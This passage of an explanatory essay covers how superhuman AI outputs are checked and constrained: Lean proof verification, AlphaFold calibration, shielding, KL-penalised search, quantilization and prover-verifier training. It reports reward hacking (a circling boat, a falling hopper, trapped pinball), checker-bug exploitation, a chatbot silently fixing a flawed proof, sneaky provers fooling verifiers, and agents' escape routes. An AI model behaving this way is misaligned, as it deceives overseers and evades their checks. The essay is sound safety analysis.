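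Independent checking of the rest has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that Lean hasn't checked, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

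Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model correctly solves 350 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2 percent of the others. That gives 73 wrong proofs, or 17 percent of everything it appears to have solved. If it had solved the same 350 out of only 500 problems, there would be 3 wrong proofs, or less than 1 percent. The model's failure rate on other problems therefore affects how much you should trust an unchecked manuscript, but it doesn't matter for a proof that Lean has checked.

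People's proofs contain errors too. The start-up Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers when it formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine describes the errors as minor and correctable.

### What a proof checker has to get right

The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as presenting the argument before "having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

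A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four tests:

| Question | How they tested it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis? | Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib |
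| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one? | Two programs compared its theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
| Is every step valid? | Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

Only the first test needs a person to judge what the mathematics means, and it covers a short statement and the definitions behind it, not 17 million lines. Computers do nearly all of the rest. Two of the checkers took about 28 minutes and 3 minutes, not counting the time to compile the code, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news report. By comparison, Alpöge had worked on the problem for about six weeks.

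Those few minutes don't include the time needed to write the proof in a form that a computer can check. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that an earlier OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, took 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalize and verify.

Checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that led Lean to accept a tiny, invalid proof of a theorem whose real formal proof takes 13 million lines. Such bugs matter more when an AI system writes the proofs. Training that rewards the system whenever the checker accepts its work could teach it to exploit a bug, as OpenAI's boat learned to circle the lagoon. Running several separately written checkers helps because they are unlikely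 to share a bug. The checkers of Alpöge's proof also worked from an exported file that couldn't run any code hidden in the original.

Even a perfect proof checker can't show that the formal statement is the one people care about. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the mathematical sense. This is the first half of a famous prize problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists confirmed that the formal statement, written in Lean, matched the problem, though they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, disagreed in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He says OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description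 of the problem excludes unless the solver also establishes certain other properties. Woit is objecting to the statement that was proved, not to the logic, so checking the Lean code can't settle the disagreement.

A Lean proof may not show that the written proof published with it is correct, either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They told a chatbot to turn a written proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true, but it wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1.) The chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof, which could mislead readers into thinking the written proof was correct.

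Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. At one step, the written proof controls one function using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is proved differently. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't establish that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch matters little if you only want to know whether the theorem is true, but you still have to check the written proof if you want to learn from it or reuse one of its steps.

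### Tests against the world

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts from the order of the amino acids. Nobody can prove the shape from axioms, so to check a prediction, researchers have to measure the real protein, for example by firing X-rays at crystals of it. This can take months or longer for a single protein, and AlphaFold has made predictions for 200 million.

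AlphaFold therefore gives each amino acid in its prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score, called *pLDDT*, estimates how well the prediction would agree with a measurement. Agreement depends on how many distances between nearby atoms the prediction gets roughly right. DeepMind treats predictions that score above 90 as very reliable and advises against interpreting the shape of regions that score below 50. In the predictions for human proteins that DeepMind released in 2021, about 58 percent of the amino acids scored above 70.

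In the same year John Jumper and his colleagues, who built the system, compared the scores with measurements for 10,795 protein chains. The line that best fitted the results was:

measured agreement = 0.997 × predicted agreement − 1.17

A chain with a predicted score of 90 would thus have a measured score of about 88.6 on average, so the forecasts were well calibrated overall. The correlation was 0.76, so the predicted scores accounted for about 58 percent of the variation in the measured ones. Individual predictions could still be far off. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues later compared predictions directly with X-ray data and found that even some predictions made with very high confidence had parts of the protein in the wrong place. One reason is that pLDDT describes local shape, so two sections can each be right while the angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold provides a separate estimate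 for that kind of error.

A system's confidence in its answers is weak evidence until somebody has checked how well that confidence matches the truth. KataGo's win estimates, for example, were badly wrong against Wang and colleagues' attacker. AlphaFold's confidence scores deserve more trust because researchers have tested them against thousands of structures, but they deserve less for proteins unlike those in the test.

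### A filter on each action

Proofs and measurements suit systems that hand over an answer and wait. A system that controls a machine acts continually, and a person can't study each action first. A program can check the actions instead. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues developed a general method for this, called *shielding*, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). It works roughly as follows:

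1. Engineers build a simplified model of the environment. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and everything the surroundings might do in response.
2. They write down a precise safety rule, such as "the car never hits the wall".
3. A program marks every situation that breaks the rule. It then marks any situation in which every available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this until there is nothing left to mark.
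4. While the system runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked situation. The system chooses freely among the rest.

The third step catches actions that look harmless now but make an accident unavoidable later. For example, suppose a toy car moves as many squares per turn as its speed. Before each move, it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same. The car is travelling at speed 3, five squares from a wall.

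| Action | Squares moved | Squares left | Squares needed to stop | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate to 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Block |
| Hold at 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Block |
| Brake to 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Allow |

None of the three actions makes the car hit the wall on this turn, but the first two guarantee a crash soon afterwards. An unmarked situation always has at least one permitted action, because otherwise the third step would have marked it. So if the model is right and the car starts in an unmarked situation, the car can never hit the wall.

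This guarantee doesn't depend on predicting the system, because a shield needs only the situation, the action and the rule. It could supervise a driver far more skilled than its designers, or one that drives at random. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several learning tasks and found that the shielded systems did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every case and learned better in most.

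Google has used a similar idea in its data centres. In 2018 it let a DeepMind system directly control the cooling equipment in several of them. Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picked the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions when it was too unsure of their effects. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen actions against limits set by the operators before carrying them out. Operators could take back control at any time.

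According to DeepMind's own figures, energy savings were about 12 percent at first and about 30 percent after some months, as the system gathered more data. The operators had kept the limits narrower than necessary, giving up some savings for reliability. One operator was amazed that the system had learned to use cold winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The operators hadn't predicted this, but they already knew which temperatures and pressures the equipment could tolerate, and the control system could check those limits.

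Cooling is well suited to a filter because sensors measure most of what matters, temperatures usually change slowly enough for someone to step in, and engineers had years of experience with what damages the equipment.

### When the checker lacks the facts

Yudkowsky gives an example of a solution that people couldn't check by inspecting it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces. But if you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without explaining the design or running the machine, they couldn't recognize it as a solution because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. He calls a system *strongly* uncontainable if it can use facts we don't know to form plans that we couldn't recognize in advance as successful.

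AlphaEvolve's way of multiplying matrices was surprising but not strongly uncontainable, since anyone who knows the definition of matrix multiplication can verify it. People can't verify a strongly uncontainable plan by inspecting it, but they may still be able to test it. If someone built the machine and switched it on, the householder could feel the cold air and would know that it worked without understanding why.

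But a trial has to be safe to run, and it reveals only the effects that people measure. From the 1930s, for example, manufacturers filled air conditioners and other cooling machines with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed much safer than earlier refrigerants because they didn't burn and were far less poisonous. The machines passed every obvious test. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Nobody could recover the gases that had already leaked, and they stay in the atmosphere for decades.

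A shield built in 1930 wouldn't have helped, because its model would have included fire and poison but not ozone. The toy car's shield has the same weakness. Suppose the car is six squares from the wall at speed 3. The shield lets it hold that speed for another turn, since this leaves exactly the three squares it needs to stop. If the car then hits a patch of ice that isn't in the model and its brakes fail for one turn, it uses up all three squares and is still moving when it reaches the wall. Adding ice to the model fixes the problem, but someone has to think of that hazard first.

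Engineers can list most of the hazards on a small track or in a cooling plant. The hazards of a general model with access to software and networks are much harder to list. A shield built from what OpenAI knew before July's attack on Hugging Face could have classed the escape routes of OpenAI's agents as safe.

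## Can a superhuman system be made more predictable, and at what cost?

A shield blocks only the hazards somebody put in its model. Developers can instead limit how far a system departs from what people would do, which guards against some hazards nobody listed. But a superhuman system's best moves are often ones people wouldn't make, so the limit may make the system weaker.

### Charging for unusual moves

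Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, start with a network that imitates people and make a program pay for departing from it. Let h(a) be the network's probability for move a, π(a) the program's own probability of playing it, and Q(a) the program's estimate of its value. The program chooses π to maximize:

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/h(a))

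The first sum is the expected value. The second is the *KL divergence* of the program's policy from the human one. It is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as the program puts more probability on moves that people rarely play. The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

At the best choice of π, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't raise the total. That requires Q(a) − λ · ln(π(a)/h(a)) to be the same for every move, which rearranges to:

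π(a) ∝ h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

AlphaGo's network gave move 37 a probability of 0.0001 of being played by a human. A favourite with a probability of 0.3 would start 3,000 times as likely. The two moves become equally likely when exp(difference in value/λ) reaches 3,000, so the rare move's value has to be higher by λ · ln 3,000, or about 8λ.

The table measures value as the chance of winning and ignores all other moves. The last column assumes that the rare move is better by 10 percentage points.

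| λ | Advantage the rare move needs to catch up | Chance that the program plays it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 points | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 40 points | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 16 points | 5% |
| 0.01 | 8 points | 88% |
| 0.005 | 4 points | over 99.99% |

Halving λ from 0.02 to 0.01 turns a move the program almost never plays into one it nearly always plays. When λ is above about 0.125, the rare move remains less likely than the favourite even if the rare move is certain to win and the favourite is certain to lose.

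Jacob and colleagues used this exact penalty for the board game Diplomacy. For chess and Go, they used an ordinary AlphaGo-style tree search, with the human network supplying the prior probabilities. This search also pulls the program towards human play, but its formula is slightly different because it measures the divergence in the other direction. Under AlphaGo's selection rule, c/√N plays roughly the role of λ, where c is the exploration constant and N is the number of simulations. With c = 2, c/√N is 0.28 after 50 simulations but only 0.009 after 50,000. The pull therefore fades as the search goes on, which is how AlphaGo could search with a network trained on human games and still play move 37.

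Jacob and colleagues ran only 50 simulations per move, so the pull stayed strong. This is how often the program's first choice matched the human's move:

| Players | Network alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest pull tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
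| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A little search made the program more human-like, presumably because people look ahead too. The gain was largest for the strongest chess players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia less accurate, but they used the settings of a standard engine.

The program also got stronger, so over this range there was no trade-off between predictability and strength. With suitable settings, it won more than 85 percent of games against the network alone, a lead of about 300 Elo points.

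But the range ends well below superhuman play. Jacob and colleagues note that Maia is hundreds of points weaker than the 1900-rated players it imitates, so the search may have done little more than close that gap. They didn't play the program against people or a top engine. AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 points from its full search, and their experiment doesn't measure how much of that gain a program could keep while staying this close to human play.

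The 40-move game from the discussion of match rates suggests that most of the loss would come from removing the last few disagreements. An amateur disagreed with the engine 18 times, harmlessly in 15 cases and losing 33 percentage points in each of the other 3. Suppose that the engine's choice is better by 0.2 points in each harmless case, and that people play the amateur's move 40 percent of the time and the engine's 10 percent. If λ is 0.01 and the engine always plays its most probable move, it keeps its original choice only when that choice is better by at least 1.4 points. It would then play the amateur's move in all 15 harmless cases, giving up 3 points in total, and the match rate would rise from 55 to 92.5 percent. Removing the last 3 disagreements would give up another 99 points, the rest of the engine's advantage.

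If real games are like this, making the system more predictable weakens its play only slightly at first, and then severely. The moves that remain hard to predict would also be the ones that decide the game.

Staying close to human play can even improve a program's results when it needs other players to cooperate. Diplomacy has seven players who make and break alliances and all move at once. A strong order is of little use if it depends on support from an ally who doesn't see the point of it. In the version without conversation, a program with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent more than a search with no penalty.

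### Sampling from the best fraction

The penalty can fail when the value estimate is wrong, because a high enough Q overcomes any fixed λ. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent in games it was about to lose, and an error that large could make a program play very differently from humans.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method whose limit holds however high the score is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls it *quantilization*. It starts from a *base distribution*, such as the probabilities with which people would take each action. A *quantilizer* sorts the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities. Under the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), actions that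 tie at the cut-off split the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

Both of Taylor's bounds follow quickly from this definition. Write D(a) for the base probability of an action. The kept actions have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer has to divide each one by q to make them add up to 1. An action it keeps therefore has probability D(a)/q, or less if only part of it fits under the cut-off, and an action it discards has probability zero. So:

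probability of a ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), which the score leaves out and which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the base distribution

Here is an invented example with q = 0.1:

| Plan | How often people choose it | Score | Hidden cost | How often the quantilizer chooses it |
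|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 50 | $0 | 0% |
| Careful | 31% | 60 | $0 | 10% |
| Clever | 8% | 80 | $0 | 80% |
| Reckless | 1% | 100 | $1,000 | 10% |

People score 56 on average, at a hidden cost of $10. The quantilizer scores 80 at a cost of $100, and a system that maximizes the score gets 100 at a cost of $1,000. The quantilizer's cost is exactly ten times the human cost, so the bound can't be tighter in general.

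At q = 0.01, a quantilizer plays a move like AlphaGo's, with a base probability of 0.0001, at most 1 percent of the time, even if its search shows that the move wins. To play it for certain, q must be 0.0001 or less, which raises the cost bound to at least 10,000 times the base cost. If people cause a serious accident once in a million actions, a 10,000-fold bound allows one in a hundred.

Finding rare actions also takes a lot of computation. As *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains, you can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many samples from a model of human behaviour and keeping the best. With n samples, no action becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the model, so n corresponds to 1/q. Ten thousand samples would include a move of probability 0.0001 only about 63 percent of the time.

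Taylor proved that no other method offers a better guarantee under the same assumptions. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a strategy makes some action far more likely than people do, all of the hidden harm might come from that action. Among the strategies that never make an action more than 1/q times as likely as people do, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. Adding a bonus for human-like actions to the score and then always taking the best action doesn't solve the problem, because the system settles on one action and nothing limits the hidden harm of that action.

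The bound assumes that hidden benefits don't cancel out hidden costs. Suppose half of what people do has an unmeasured benefit of $1 million and the other half an unmeasured cost of $1 million. The average cost is zero, so a bound of ten times the average is also zero, but the best-scoring tenth might come entirely from the costly half. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

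Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks whose scores were deliberately poor measures of the goal. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to stay up and move forward, but its score measured only how far it leaned forward. A program trained on that score leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the trained program trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points. In the third task, a car earned more by staying on a hill than by driving to the finish.

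Quantilizers did better than score-maximizing programs on all three tasks, as measured by what the designer wanted. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Taylor's guarantee applied only to Pinball, one of the two tasks where they did worse, so it was a poor guide to where the method would help. A practical difficulty is the small amount of training data, since a quantilizer with q = 0.01 learns from only a hundredth of the demonstrations, about 38 out of 3,835 in the hopping task.

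### Many moves

Everything above concerns a single choice. When a system quantilizes each of n choices in a row, the multiplier can grow from 1/q to 1/qⁿ. Suppose a harm occurs only if a system makes five particular choices in a row, each of which people make 1 percent of the time. A person who makes each choice independently causes the harm once in 10 billion attempts. A system that quantilizes every choice with q = 0.1 can make each one 10 percent of the time, which would cause the harm once in 100,000 attempts. With q = 0.01, it could cause the harm every time.

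The multiplier stays at 1/q if each choice has its own separate penalty and doesn't affect what comes next. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions by treating the hidden harm as an unknown penalty at each step, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. A per-step penalty covers harms that add up, such as pollution, better than harms that need several steps to fit together, such as breaking into a computer.

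A quantilizer could instead choose among plans for the whole game, using a single q. Its expected cost over the game would then be at most 1/q times the human expected cost. But that factor of 1/q has to cover all the moves together. With q = 0.01 and 100 moves, an even split lets the system make each of its moves only 4.7 percent more likely than people do, because 1.047¹⁰⁰ is about 100. Making certain a single move that people choose with probability 0.0001 would take a factor of 10,000, which is more than the 100 allowed for the whole game.

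*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting optimization in this way would significantly reduce performance, because the limit restricts all of a system's planning, including the harmless parts. It doesn't expect the benefits to justify that loss. It is more positive about *myopic* training, which gives a system no credit for results beyond a fixed time and so no reason to develop elaborate long-term schemes. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, one of its writers says that how to train a modern language model to be a quantilizer is "an open problem".

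### Answers that weaker partners can follow

It can also be enough for people to follow a system's choices afterwards, even if nobody would have predicted them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using language models that solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

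The team then trained a large model, the *prover*, together with a much smaller one, the *verifier*:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples whose answers are known.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. When helpful, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. When sneaky, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do.
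3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, and the cycle repeats.

After several rounds, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as before any of this training, and the solutions were correct more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

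Training worked well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable and produced weak provers that were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover produced provers that performed well but were also hard to follow. The team can't rule out that better settings would have fixed these two cases. If the pattern is real, a system can become too capable for a given verifier to train it this way.

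The sneaky solutions are a worry because they also got harder for people to catch as training went on, although the team warns that this finding came from a pilot study with design flaws. The method needed problems with known answers, which people lack when a system knows more than they do.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the legibility tax by keeping its reasoning separate from its proof. It could find the answer by any method and then write an explanation for the checker. This would take extra work but would not make the answer worse.

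### Chess with a weak partner

What a system gives up to be more predictable has been easier to measure in chess. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built programs that share a game with a much weaker partner in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). In their tag-team version, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two can't consult. The strong partner therefore has to avoid positions where only a brilliant follow-up works, because the weak one may have to find it. The weak partner was a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100.

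The best of these programs considers who might play the next two moves, predicts what they would do, and averages the results. Paired with a weak partner, Maia, it scored 66.5 percent against Leela paired with the same Maia. In ordinary chess against Leela, it scored only 14 percent, which by the Elo formula makes it about 315 points weaker. A second program, which learned by playing the team game, scored 12.5 percent in ordinary chess, and a third, which added a tree search to Maia, scored 0.5 percent.

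In the tag-team games, the best program played slightly weaker moves than Leela but gained more from its weak partner's smaller mistakes. Its own moves lowered its side's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points each, compared with 1.16 for Leela's, a loss of 0.21 points. Its partner's moves lowered that chance by an average of 3.37 points each, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner, a gain of 0.84 points.

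Only part of that gain came from the program helping its own partner. It also set traps for Leela's weak partner, which lost an extra 1.38 points on the next move as a result. A good model of weaker players is useful for both helping and deceiving them.

The programs also did worse with partners they weren't designed for. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the standard Maia with models of 23 individual players, the best program's median score fell to 53.3 percent, though it still won clearly with 18 of them. When they used a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength as Maia instead, programs designed for Maia lost. The team didn't test any of this with people, so it isn't known whether a human partner would find the moves easier to follow.

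### When the human example is wrong

A system kept close to human behaviour is only as safe as that behaviour. Suppose human staff misstate a refund rule in 2 percent of calls. A perfect imitation would misstate it equally often, and you could forecast its error rate very accurately. If the misstatement pleases customers and the score measures their satisfaction, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could misstate the rule in up to 20 percent of calls.

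*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but a determined search for the best apple using a faulty test might find only bad ones. It also asks where a trusted heap would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the same problem for language models that imitate human writing. If you ask such a model for a good person's plan, it may write as someone who merely believes they are good. Keeping only the most impressive plans also makes it more likely that one of them comes from imitating a deceptive AI.

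Some errors are so widespread that no amount of human data would reveal them. In the 1930s, a system that imitated refrigeration engineers would have chosen chlorofluorocarbons, and so would a quantilizer. The choice would have surprised nobody. Similarly, anyone who had watched OpenAI's boat circle the lagoon a few times could easily have predicted what it would do next.

Predictability can be dangerous when an opponent can use it. Wang and colleagues' attacker was able to predict KataGo's replies, which helped it win, whereas one unexpected move from KataGo spoiled Shin's preparation. A company that guards a computer network with an AI system would want its staff, but not intruders, to be able to predict what the system will do.
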